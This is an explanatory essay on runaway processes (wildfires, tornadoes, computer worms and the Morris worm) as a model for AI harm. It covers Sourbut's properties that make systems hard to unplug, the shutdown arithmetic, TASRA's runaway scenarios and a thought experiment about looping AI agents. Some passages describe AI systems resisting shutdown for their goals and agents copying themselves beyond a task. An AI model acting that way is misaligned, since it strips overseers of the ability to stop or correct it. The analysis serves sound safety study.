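# Unintended runaway processes as a model for AI-driven harm

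## What an unintended runaway process is, and why AI is compared to one

An unintended runaway process keeps itself going or growing after the people who started it would want it to stop, and does harm they never meant to do. For example, a land manager lights a small fire to clear brush, the wind rises, and the fire crosses the boundary. Or a programmer releases a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help, and it spreads far more aggressively than planned, as the Morris worm did in 1988. Both people had limited aims, but regretting what they started doesn't stop it, because the fire has new fuel to burn and the worm has new machines to infect.

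People who work on AI safety use such processes as a model for one way AI could do harm. Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut the practical question behind the comparison: "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" The answer is yes for a program on a single laptop, but it is less clear for software that runs on thousands of machines, that many people have copies of, and that businesses rely on every day.

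### What the term covers

A runaway process must sustain itself, usually through a feedback loop, in which the process's output becomes its input so that a change can amplify itself. Burning grass, for example, heats the grass beside it until that burns too. An oil spill does lasting damage, but it is not a runaway process because spilled oil does not make more oil. An unintended runaway process must also continue against the wishes of the people who started it. A chain of shops that grows by reinvesting its profits has a feedback loop, but it does not qualify because its owners want it to grow.

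An unintended runaway process differs from two other sources of AI harm. One is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause damage on purpose, for instance by altering a delivery drone's software so that it carries explosives. Remedies for misuse focus on denying that person access, deterring them or catching them. The other is an AI system that seeks power for goals of its own. A system pursuing almost any goal will often do better at it if nobody can switch it off, which gives it an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Sourbut treats that as a question about motives, separate from the mechanics of unplugging, which include everything that would make a system hard to stop even if, like a grass fire, it had no motives at all.

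Real events can fit more than one of these categories. A criminal's worm may spread far beyond its targets, against the criminal's wishes. An AI agent (an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps) might copy itself to other computers because copying happened to help with a harmless task. The distinctions matter most for prevention, since vetting users doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Once something is spreading, someone has to find and stop the copies whatever the original intention was, so experience with accidents also helps in the other cases.

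### Wiener's warning about time

The idea that people might lose control of a machine merely by being too slow goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put in, and that they can therefore always step in and correct it. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it.

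Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build. But if they understand it only long after it has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly cannot avoid hitting a wall. A working off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator's position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but the brain no longer receives signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. His master comes home in time to save him, but Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search the library for the right spell.

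Another of Wiener's examples shows that a slow process can also run away. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner fails because the stock builds up before the owner gets the news. Wiener held that such problems arise wherever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. The danger therefore depends on how fast the process moves relative to the people or institutions watching it.

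AI researchers have more often taken up a different sentence from the same article, which says to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose people really desire. Wiener limited this warning to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they are running. The purpose of such a machine has to be exactly right, but if people can interfere in time, they can correct a badly chosen purpose.

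### Harm without a culprit

Wiener pictured one machine and one operator. Sixty years later, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell complained in *TASRA* (2023) that most research on large-scale AI risk still focused on much the same case, a single advanced system whose aims differ from those of its makers. *TASRA* uses a fault tree, a method from safety engineering that divides all possible failures into branches so that none is missed. It divides them by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they intend it. Deliberate weaponisation has its own branches, and two others describe runaway harm.

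In the branch Critch and Russell call "diffusion of responsibility," no single institution is mainly to blame for the harm. Their real example is the 2010 stock market "flash crash," in which trading programs from many firms interacted. In their main illustration, which is fictional, companies buy software to help managers, then let it take over management. Automated firms close deals faster with one another, and firms that keep human staff fall behind. Eventually a group of automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing forms a closed loop that supplies everything it needs. By the time its side effects begin to damage farmland, water and air, people depend on it for necessities and cannot agree on when or how to stop it. Critch and Russell cite fossil fuels as a real industry that people built and now struggle to regulate or shut down.

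The other branch covers cases where one team is responsible and its product has larger effects than it expected. In the accompanying story, a company tests an advice chatbot for six months, finds that users like it, and releases a free version that runs offline. More than half of people in their twenties come to use it. The bot often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. During the test, a user who heard this might have considered quitting a job and then let the thought pass. After the release, whole groups of friends hear the same advice at once, reinforce one another, and leave their jobs and colleges together. The test could not have revealed this effect because it recruited only individuals, never a circle of friends. The company cannot shut down the released version because it runs offline.

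The right behaviour for a system depends on how many copies of it are running. A bot can harmlessly persuade one person to have lunch in Central Park, but if a million bots each do the same, they cause a dangerous crush. Stories like this show that large harm without bad intent is conceivable, but because they are invented, they can't show how often it happens.

### Complex systems and the limits of engineering

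The theory of complex systems offers an explanation for why the chatbot's makers missed the outcome despite testing their product. A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can work out its overall behaviour by studying the parts one by one. *Uncertain Times* (American Scientist, 2020) gives much the same definition but calls the parts "agents". Traffic, markets and epidemics are standard examples. *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (Steinhardt, 2023) argues that deep neural networks, the technology behind current AI, are complex *adaptive* systems, whose components also adjust to their surroundings and to one another.

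Attempts to steer such systems tend to backfire. For example, a city widens its highways to relieve congestion, but the extra capacity attracts more drivers and traffic ends up worse than before. A park brings in a predator to control an invasive species, and the predator also eats native animals. Steinhardt attributes this difficulty to feedback loops, which make a system resist or overreact to interventions, and to emergence, in which the whole system behaves in ways that no individual component accounts for.

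He considers engineers' three standard defences against failure inadequate here. Reliability means getting the same result every time, but a message that an agency repeats reliably through every channel can provoke a backlash. Modularity means keeping parts separate so that a fault stays local, but in adaptive systems the parts grow into one another. For example, the branches of the US government were designed as separate powers but have over time found ways to reach beyond their original scope. Redundancy means having spares, which is useful in a bridge, but in something that people are trying to understand or switch off, it means more places to look and more parts to disable.

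The essay's examples give the comparison only limited support, because they are schematic and name no city or park. A note at the end credits the language model GPT-4 with producing them. Steinhardt also addressed an obvious objection, that markets and ecosystems consist of people and animals pursuing their own ends, while a neural network consists of numbers. He replied that adaptive structures might form inside a network, which was speculative, and that a deployed network is part of a larger system of users, companies and other software, all of which adapt. The second reply is enough here, since a runaway process doesn't require anything inside the network to have goals. Steinhardt conceded in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks.

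Complexity is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster. Jay Forrester, an engineer who pioneered computer modelling of feedback, built a model of the world economy, and its results suggested that poor countries might be better placed than rich ones to survive coming pressures. As Works in Progress' *Magical Systems Thinking* recounts, world output is now about five times its 1970 level, and the death rate from air pollution almost halved between 1990 and 2021, which the model should have ruled out. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Regulation Fit for Complexity* advises regulators to accept that they navigate complex systems rather than control them, and warns that the illusion of control is particularly dangerous. Wrongly believing that we can foresee where things will go wrong seems nearly as dangerous.

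### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Sourbut answered the Foreign Office question with a list of six properties, and enough of any one of them can make a system hard to stop.

| Property | How it obstructs stopping | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains reach or power faster than people can react | A flash flood |
| Imperceptibility | People do not see its growth, or the harm it is heading for, until late | A hidden reservoir of a pathogen |
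| Robustness | Many parts can carry on alone, so people must find and disable each one | A decentralised insurgency |
| Dependence | People rely on the system and lose something when it stops | A large bank |
| Defence | The system fights back, or deters people from trying | An army |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself, spreads or grows | An invasive weed |

Some of these properties can offset each other. Spotting a meteorite years ahead makes up for its speed, and a quick-witted hiker may escape a flood that nobody forecast. Other properties reinforce each other, especially expansionism. Anything that grows by a constant factor is at first too small to notice and later too large to contain, and its extra copies can replace any that are destroyed. Sourbut observes that people fighting an expanding system mostly try to remove or protect whatever it grows on. Very often they end up waiting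 for the fuel or other resource to run out, as with some wildfires, or living with the system, as with endemic disease.

Several of the six result from ordinary good practice. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious defect, and they plan for someone unplugging a machine, by accident or on purpose. Customers reward products that work fast and that they can build a business on. Sourbut expected the earliest obstacles to unplugging AI to come from dependence, including people's emotional attachment to AI companions. Dependence also complicates the "we" in the officials' question, because everyone who benefits from a system has some reason to oppose its removal. Companies are a notable example because, as If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Can we just pull the plug?* points out, they earn revenue from these systems.

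### The arithmetic of stopping

To stop a process, people have to notice it, decide to stop it, and carry out the decision. The response time is the total time these steps take. Of Sourbut's properties, imperceptibility delays noticing, dependence prolongs the decision, and robustness and defence slow its execution. Rapidity and expansionism increase the harm done per hour without changing the response time.

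If a process doubles every *d* hours and a response takes *T* hours to take effect, the process grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in the meantime. Suppose the response takes 24 hours, which is quick for a large organisation. A process that doubles every ten hours goes through 2.4 doublings in that time and grows about fivefold, while one that doubles every hour goes through 24 doublings and grows by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million.

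A real process can grow 17 million-fold only if there is room for it. A worm that starts on one computer and can infect only 100,000 will have reached nearly all of them before the seventeenth hour, and the response comes seven hours later, when almost none are left to protect. In practice, such a large growth figure means that the process will reach its natural limits before anyone intervenes.

By the same formula, saving time matters more when a process doubles faster. Cutting the response from 24 hours to 12 reduces the growth of a process that doubles every ten hours from about 5.3-fold to 2.3-fold. For a process that doubles every hour, it reduces growth from 17 million-fold to 4,096-fold. A kill switch, a prepared technical or legal means of ordering and carrying out a shutdown, may help less than expected because it shortens only the time spent acting. Suppose that noticing takes ten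 hours, deciding takes twelve and acting takes two. A switch that acts instantly still leaves 22 hours, in which the hourly process grows 4.2 million-fold. If acting still takes two hours but deciding takes two instead of twelve, the total falls to 14 hours and the growth to about 16,000-fold.

Whether people can stop a runaway process depends on how fast it spreads and how much of the spread they have to block. Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new infections that each existing one produces, and the same number can describe copies of a program. The number of copies grows only if *R* is above 1. If people prevent a share *p* of the new copies, each existing copy produces an average of *R*(1 − *p*) new ones. Growth ends once this falls below 1, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*.

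With *R* = 3, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, so defenders must prevent more than two thirds of new copies for the process to die out. A hundred copies would produce 300 more. If defenders prevent 60 per cent of those, 120 get through, then 144 in the next round, and the process keeps growing. If they prevent 70 per cent, 90 get through, then 81, then about 73, and the process shrinks. Defenders can therefore end the spread without stopping every copy, but many more copies get through if they only just clear the threshold. At 70 per cent, the original hundred lead to about 900 more before the spread dies out, compared with about 43 at 90 per cent.

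*R* does not measure speed. A worm whose copies reproduce within an hour and a disease that takes ten days to pass from one person to the next may both have an *R* of 3. Defenders must block two thirds of transmissions in both cases, but the worm doubles in about 38 minutes and the disease in a little over six days. An *R* below 1 achieves containment, which means keeping a process within a boundary while it still runs, but it does not remove the copies that already exist. Shutdown, which means ending the process everywhere it runs, takes further work.

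The threshold is also an average, so if defenders block 95 per cent of the spread in well-run networks and almost none in neglected ones, the process can keep growing in the neglected ones even though the overall figure looks safe. People also change their behaviour in response to the numbers. Steinhardt noted that during parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society behaved as if it were trying to hold *R* near 1, because people became less careful when case counts fell and more careful when they rose, which made many policies less effective.

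### Arguing from analogy

The simplest argument from runaway processes to AI is that we cannot unplug computer viruses, so we could not unplug AI. People who make this argument add that an AI model is also a file. The file holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* sets out the logic of all such arguments: a known thing B has a feature C, and a new thing A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways, so A has C too. Such an argument therefore depends on whether the similarities between A and B are relevant to C.

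Computer viruses and AI models are both easy to copy, but AI models can be much larger. A typical virus takes up a few megabytes or less, while the full version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), takes up hundreds of gigabytes, too much to go unnoticed on an ordinary laptop. This difference seriously weakens the analogy if the worry is that a model will hide on strangers' home computers, but it hardly matters if the worry is that thousands of people will keep copies on purpose.

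The premise about viruses also has a weakness, because people mostly remember the ones that spread out of control. Suppose programmers release a thousand self-copying programs, 990 die out within a day, and the other ten make the news. Anyone who reasons from those ten will conclude that such programs are always unstoppable, even though 99 per cent of them stopped. The figures are made up, but the bias is real, since hardly anyone writes the history of a worm that died out on its second machine.

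Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, collects ten comparisons from the debate, including Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice and a description of AI as an engineered virus that gets harder and harder to contain. He objects that speakers pick the comparison that suits their conclusion. For example, a researcher who likens training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming until it grows up and attacks, could as easily have chosen a golden retriever. Barnett accepts analogies that explain a new concept or convey a picture. He would accept one as evidence only from someone who had searched for all the relevant examples, including unwelcome ones, and worked out how often each outcome occurred.

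Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), among them a brain, a tool, an alien, a weapon, a pollutant and a complex adaptive system. Each directs policymakers to different concerns. Calling AI a product suggests product-safety law, and calling it a complex adaptive system suggests unpredictability and sudden thresholds. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures more than those who read about it as a "virus", although a majority in both groups favoured them. So the choice of image has an effect, if a limited one. Maas does not ask people to give up analogies, only to choose them more carefully.

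*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that nobody understands it well enough to draw confident parallels. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* objects specifically to the comparison with biological risk. It argues that disease control has mandatory reporting, well-known bodies that receive the reports, and established standards for handling dangerous organisms, and that AI had nothing comparable at the time of writing. If that is right, a contained outbreak may offer little reassurance about AI, which lacks those institutions.

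Barnett's critics replied that his alternative was no more rigorous. He had described a future in which AI systems fit into society as helpful, closely supervised assistants, and had called it a simple extension of existing trends. David Manheim answered that extending a trend without an explicit model is also informal judgement, or "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and that an analogy at least lets the reader see the argument. Chris Leong suggested that writers pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain why they prefer theirs. Both replies have some merit, but neither shows how to estimate the probability of AI-driven harm from a handful of famous disasters.

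Past cases still have a more modest use despite these objections. A single case in which people stopped a fast, self-copying process refutes the claim that such processes can never be stopped, regardless of why that case is remembered. Failures are also informative if the record shows whether people noticed too late, argued too long or lacked the means to act. Past cases can therefore show which conditions to look for in AI, but not how things will turn out. Suppose every copy of a worm must contact one particular server before it can run. Closing that server would end the spread, so it is a choke point, meaning a part that a process depends on and that a few actors can close. This example does not show that AI can be stopped, but investigators can check whether a given AI system has a choke point, such as a cloud provider or a payment account, and who could close it.

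For that purpose, each case study has to cover the same points: who started the process and what they wanted, why they did not foresee the result, what people tried, what worked, how long it took, and what remained. The last point is easy to neglect, but it matters because a process that people have contained but not ended can grow again as soon as they relax the measures holding *R* below 1.

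## Tornadoes and escaped fires

Tornadoes are a useful first case because they organise and sustain themselves with nothing controlling them, and because people have given up on stopping them and try to get out of the way instead. They are not unintended runaway processes in the full sense, since nobody starts an ordinary tornado. People often cause wildfires, however. A driver's flat tyre started one in California in 2018, and government crews trying to prevent wildfires started two in New Mexico in 2022.

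### How a tornado forms and keeps going

The most destructive tornadoes come from rotating thunderstorms called supercells. Wind high above the ground often blows faster than the wind below it, and from a different direction, which makes the air in between roll like a log. The storm's rising air tips part of this roll upright, and a column of air several kilometres wide begins to turn inside the storm. Rain-cooled air then sinks at the back of the storm and wraps around the column. Near the ground, a smaller patch of air starts to spin, and the rising air above pulls it inwards and stretches it upwards.

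A tornado's wind becomes violent as the air is pulled inwards, just as skaters spin faster when they draw in their arms. If friction is small, wind speed multiplied by distance from the centre stays constant. Air circling at 5 metres per second a kilometre from the centre would therefore reach 50 metres per second, about 110 miles per hour, at 100 metres from the centre.

A feedback loop drives the updraft. As moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which keeps the air rising and draws in more moist air. No part of the storm directs this process. Meteorologists can't yet say which storms will produce a tornado. Most don't, even in extremely favourable conditions, and the US Storm Prediction Center's *Online Tornado FAQ* says "we don't fully understand" why. The Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) says the same.

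Most tornadoes last less than ten minutes. A tornado ends when it loses its supply of warm, moist air or of rotation, often because cold air flowing out of a thunderstorm cuts off that supply. But some kinds of cold outflow seem to help tornadoes form, so even someone who could cool the air around a storm would not know whether to do it.

### Forecasts and warnings

Storms are hard to forecast partly because small differences at the start grow into large ones. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon diverged from the original until the two had nothing in common. No network of instruments measures the air around a thunderstorm nearly that precisely.

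Large improvements in measurement can add relatively little time to a forecast. Suppose the error in a storm forecast doubles every ten minutes. Halving the initial error then makes the forecast useful for ten minutes longer, and instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only about 100 minutes, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. The doubling time is invented, but the same limit applies to any process that repeatedly magnifies errors by a constant factor.

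Forecasters can identify an afternoon when the risk of tornadoes is high, but according to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Severe Weather 101*, they cannot yet predict exactly when and where a tornado will develop, how strong it will be or what path it will take. The Storm Prediction Center issues a *watch* when conditions over a wide area favour tornadoes, and a local forecast office issues a *warning* when someone sees a tornado or radar shows threatening rotation.

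The US National Weather Service aims for an average lead time of at least 13 minutes between a warning and the tornado, with no more than 71 per cent of warnings proving false. In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found that in the twelve years to 2022 the service usually met the false-alarm target but consistently missed the lead-time target. They also compared two ways of calculating lead time, one of which gave a result 0.85 minutes, or 12 per cent, higher than the other. These figures imply a recent average of roughly seven to eight minutes.

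*Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds* (Lynch, 2026) gives a current average lead time of about 15 minutes. The difference from the official average may come from which tornadoes each one includes. The official average counts a tornado that nobody warned of as zero minutes, so it will be lower than an average over only the tornadoes that forecasters caught in advance. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) tracked the second measure. Lead times also vary with tornado strength. The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale rates tornadoes from 0 to 5 by the damage they do, and the Weather Service has met its 13-minute target for those rated EF3 or above since 2008.

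Warning of more tornadoes before they strike also means issuing more false alarms. Graham (2026), the Weather Service's director, counted 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025. If 71 per cent of them were false, the most that the target allows, there were more than 2,100 false alarms. Forecasters can reduce that number by waiting for stronger evidence, and they appear to have done so after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. Bewley and colleagues report that false alarms then fell slightly, but more tornadoes struck without warning and the average notice got shorter.

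A newer method may ease this trade-off. The Warn-on-Forecast System simulates how storms will develop over the next few hours, so forecasters do not have to wait for rotation to appear on radar. The laboratory's *2025 In a Flash* (2025) reports that in March 2025, forecasters using the system alerted emergency workers in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado. This single case does not show how much warning the system gives on average, and the system was still running as a demonstration that year.

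### Why nobody stops tornadoes

Even two hours' notice of a tornado only helps people take shelter. The National Severe Storms Laboratory receives hundreds of ideas for observing, controlling or stopping storms. It explains that a tornado contains only a tiny fraction of the energy of its parent supercell, so if someone destroyed the tornado, the storm would probably make another. To prevent that, they would have to disrupt the whole storm.

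The laboratory says that nobody has tried to disrupt a tornado. A hydrogen bomb might have enough energy to affect one, but it would do far more harm than the tornado. Conventional explosives or piles of dry ice would probably be too weak, and crews could not get them to the right place in time, since a typical tornado is on the ground for about five minutes. The Storm Prediction Center also raises a legal problem, since anyone who bombed a tornado might injure a bystander or destroy someone's property.

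People have tried to weaken hurricanes, which last for days, long enough for aircraft to reach them. From 1962 to 1983, the US government ran Project Stormfury, in which planes dropped silver iodide into the clouds just outside a hurricane's eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms where the winds are strongest. The silver iodide was supposed to freeze water droplets that were still liquid below 0°C. Freezing releases heat, which would strengthen the outer clouds until they formed a new, wider eyewall. The winds would then slow for the same reason that spinning skaters slow down when they stretch out their arms.

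Crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds dropped by 10 to 30 per cent. The researchers attributed the lack of response on the other four days to poor execution or unsuitable storms. But in a 1985 history of the project, the hurricane scientist Hugh Willoughby and colleagues concluded that the method had little prospect of working, because hurricanes contain too little supercooled water and too much natural ice. Unseeded hurricanes also formed new outer eyewalls and weakened, so the apparent successes were probably natural changes.

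Stormfury shows how hard it is to tell whether an intervention worked when every case is different and nobody can rerun one without the intervention. The Storm Prediction Center gives the same reason for not knowing what cloud seeding does to tornadoes. A storm also has no choke point, because it draws on warm air over a wide area and nobody can cut off that supply.

### The Carr Fire

On 23 July 2018, a trailer got a flat tyre on a highway near Whiskeytown, in northern California. The wheel rim scraped the road and threw sparks into dry vegetation. The driver was only trying to get somewhere and had no reason to expect a disaster, since most flat tyres don't start fires.

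Three days later the fire reached the edge of Redding, a city of about 90,000 people, and produced a vortex as strong as a serious tornado. *The Carr Fire Vortex* (Lareau, Nauslar and Abatzoglou, 2018) reconstructs it from radar and satellite data. Air was already turning along one edge of the fire. Heat from the flames drove a plume of smoke upwards until the moisture in it condensed into a thundercloud. The condensation released more heat, which helped the plume grow from 6 to 12 kilometres high in 15 minutes. As the plume grew, it pulled the rotating air together and stretched it, much as a supercell does, and the vortex reached a height of 5.2 kilometres.

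The fire vortex had winds above 143 miles per hour, equivalent to an EF3 tornado, according to a preliminary survey reported in Weather Underground's *Fire Whirl Tornado or Both Spectacular Vortex Has Scientists Buzzing* (2018). Small fire whirls are common, but most get their energy only from the heat of the flames. National Geographic's *How weird fire vortex sparked meteorological mystery* (2018) explains that a thundercloud made this one more like a tornado. Observers had recorded fire vortices of this size only a handful of times, so crews had little experience to go on.

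Earth Magazine's *Inside the inferno* reports that the vortex lasted for more than half an hour and that nobody could do anything to it. A Redding fire inspector died in it. Crews could, however, deprive the wider fire of fuel by clearing strips of ground down to bare soil. They had surrounded it by 30 August, 38 days after it began. By then it had burned about 230,000 acres, destroyed some 1,600 buildings and killed eight people.

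Firefighters call a fire "contained" when they have a line around it that they expect to hold, even if it is still burning inside. The difference between containing a fire and putting it out is close to the difference between containment and shutdown, and it explains how people can beat something they cannot switch off. Crews can lose some ground and leave some flames burning, as long as they stop the fire from reaching new fuel.

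### The Hermits Peak and Calf Canyon fires

New Mexico's largest recorded wildfire started from a burn meant to prevent wildfires. On 6 April 2022, a US Forest Service crew lit a prescribed burn in the Santa Fe National Forest, near Las Vegas, New Mexico. Crews set these fires in mild conditions to clear brush and dead wood, so that a later wildfire will have less fuel. That afternoon, wind carried embers across the burn's boundary and the crew lost control of the fire, which became the Hermits Peak fire.

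The Calf Canyon fire began even earlier, in January, when another crew burned piles of cut wood nearby. The crew believed the fire was out, but the remains smouldered through three snowfalls and flared up again in April, when strong winds spread the flames beyond the crews' control. The two fires merged later that month and together burned more than 340,000 acres and about 900 buildings.

That June, a Forest Service review found that the first crew had mostly followed an approved plan but was working in much drier conditions than it realised. There had been a long drought and little snow, and earlier thinning had left extra wood on the ground. Some nearby weather stations could have shown how dry the area was, but they were out of service or the planners did not use them. Staff also felt pressure to get the burn done after earlier delays. The plan dated from 2019, and nobody had adequately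 checked whether its assumptions still held.

The two fires escaped in different ways. At Hermits Peak, a trained and equipped crew was beside the fire and quickly noticed when it crossed the line, but it spread faster than they could put it out. At Calf Canyon, the fire was small enough to extinguish for about three months, but nobody knew it was there. More engines might have helped at Hermits Peak, while at Calf Canyon someone needed to go back and check the piles for heat.

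Thousands of firefighters worked on the combined fire, but it kept growing until the summer rains began in June. Crews declared it fully contained on 21 August, 137 days after the first burn. The fire also led to floods, because burned slopes absorb less water. The floods killed three people in July, and ash polluted the river that supplies Las Vegas with drinking water. Congress had set aside nearly $4 billion in compensation by the end of the year.

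In May the Forest Service's chief, Randy Moore, halted prescribed burning nationwide for 90 days. He said the agency carries out about 4,500 such burns a year and 99.84 per cent go to plan, so about seven do not. This is the sort of base rate that Barnett wanted from people who argue by analogy, and it shows that escapes like Hermits Peak are rare. The practice still isn't safe, since one bad escape can do more damage than thousands of successful burns prevent in a year. But giving up prescribed burns is also risky, because the fuel keeps building up.

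### The prompt tornado

In *The Prompt Tornado* (2025), John McCone, who blogs about philosophy and technology, imagines a tornado made of messages between AI systems. He presents it as a thought experiment and reports no tests. He starts from the premise that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, follow any instruction, or prompt, they receive. "LLMs don't obey humans, LLMs obey prompts," he writes, and another LLM can write a prompt as easily as a person can.

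Suppose four AI agents form a ring in which each agent's output prompts the next, and the fourth prompts the first. Each agent acts only when prompted, but the ring keeps running. McCone thinks companies could build such rings by accident. A chain of automated steps may include one person who passes work along, and automating that person's job completes the ring.

McCone next considers several loops that share an agent. He draws ten agents in four loops, with four different agents sending instructions to agent 1. If one of the four sends a hundred times as many prompts as the other three combined, agent 1 spends nearly all its time on that agent's requests. The other three may respond by sending more prompts themselves. The system can run smoothly while agent 1 has time to spare, but adding one more agent can then make agents throughout the system compete for attention, almost instantly by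 human standards.

McCone illustrates the result with a room full of obedient robots. One of them takes Bob's wine glass. Bob asks for it back and the robot agrees, but a second robot tells it to throw the glass out of the window. Bob persuades the second robot to change its instruction, but a third overrules him and tells the second to do everything in its power to get the glass thrown out. The second robot then stabs Bob in the throat so that he cannot give any more orders. No robot had a goal of its own or wished Bob any harm. McCone imagines the same thing happening to hospitals and airports, by accident or through a saboteur's prompt, and killing billions in the worst case.

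Part of this is already common practice. In an interview reported by Slashdot in June 2026, Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, said that an agent now writes his prompts. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes coding systems in which one prompt loop hands parts of a task to a second, which may start a third. But these systems divide a job into smaller jobs, unlike McCone's endless ring. The evidence that real agents influence one another comes from other sources, including tests in July 2026.

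In a simple ring each prompt leads to exactly one more, so the reproduction number *R* is 1 and the traffic continues without growing. Traffic grows only if the loops branch. In McCone's diagram agent 4 can prompt four others, each of which leads back to agent 1. If agent 4 passed every message to all four, one prompt would become four after one trip round the loops and 1,024 after five. To reverse this growth, the operators would have to block more than three quarters of the messages, so that each prompt led on average to fewer than one more per trip.

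The same diagram also shows an easy way to stop the process. All four loops pass through agents 1 and 4, so switching off either one breaks every loop. A storm has no part that can be switched off to stop it. Agents also run on computers that somebody owns and pays for, and a thousandfold rise in messages would need far more computing power. Without it, the messages would queue. Bob can only talk to the robots, but the owner of a software agent can end the program, cancel its access to the model or turn off the machine, even if the agent ignores instructions.

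McCone proposes two safeguards. The first is to make every AI system distinguish human prompts from AI prompts and ignore any AI prompt that contradicts a human one, perhaps with an eye scan to prove that the speaker is a person. This would have saved Bob's wine glass, but it would help less against the saboteur, whom McCone imagines as a human supervisor, because the saboteur's prompt would have priority too. It also leaves open how an agent should treat a human instruction that five other agents have relayed and possibly changed.

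The second safeguard is an agent that floods the others with orders to be quiet when the volume of messages passes a limit. McCone compares it to a circuit breaker, but a circuit breaker cuts the current, while this agent adds messages to an overloaded system and relies on the others to obey them. A rate limit, which is software that refuses to deliver more than a set number of messages per minute, would work without the agents' obedience. It would need to reserve capacity for human instructions so that they didn't wait in the queue with the other messages.

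Dependence, one of Sourbut's six properties, could still make it hard to shut the agents down. In one of McCone's examples, the agents coordinate air traffic and a fleet of pilotless planes, and ending their programs in mid-flight could cause the crashes that the operators want to prevent. The operators would need to have arranged another way to land the planes before the trouble began. Shutdown could also be difficult if the loops run through forty companies, because each can switch off only its own agents and possibly none can see the whole loop.

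## Computer worms: Morris, Conficker and WannaCry

A worm spreads without anyone directing it, as a fire does, but every copy runs on a computer that its owner can switch off. Worms are still hard to stop because thousands of owners have to act, and many of them don't know that anything is wrong.

The first programs called worms were meant to be useful. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built them between 1979 and 1981 to share work among several machines. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, reports in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) that some of them "did 'get away' during the tests". The Morris worm of November 1988 spread out of control on a far larger scale. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford, who helped to fight the worm, later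 described it as the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

### What Morris wanted

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how weak the security of computer networks was. But the Los Angeles Times' *Student Tells How ‘Worm’ Went Wild* (1990) quotes him telling the jury that he wanted to see whether he could write a program that would "spread as widely as possible".

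Before the trial, people could judge Morris's intentions only from the program. He refused to talk to Cornell's commission, which could therefore only speculate about his reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) objected to colleagues who called the worm a harmless experiment when nobody had heard from its author. He noted that the code contained no instructions to damage files, which its author could easily have added. But it also had no means of halting the spread, so he doubted that anyone had started it by accident or meant it to stay small.

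The worm was only partly unintended. Morris meant to break into other people's computers but not to paralyse them. He released the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide where it came from, and he designed it to use little processing time because slowing a machine down would attract attention.

The Morris worm could enter a computer in four ways. A testing feature in a common mail program let a sender submit commands in place of an address. A directory program called "finger" accepted more input than it had room for, and the excess could overwrite its memory with new instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, using a built-in list of 432 words and then the computer's own dictionary, and it exploited lists of trusted machines, whose users could log in without a password. It could infect only two types of computer, Sun and VAX, running a version of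 the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley.

### One time in seven

Morris expected copies of the worm to reach the same computer repeatedly. If they all stayed, they would slow the machine down and reveal the worm, so he designed each new copy to check whether another was already there. But an administrator could protect a machine by writing a small program that always answered "yes" to this check. According to the court, Morris therefore programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

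The code worked slightly differently. Spafford's analysis found that one arriving copy in seven skipped the check and never quit, which made it "immortal". When one of the other six found an existing copy, the two programs exchanged random numbers to decide, with equal odds, which would quit. Either way, a machine ends up with about one ordinary copy plus a seventh of all the copies that have ever arrived.

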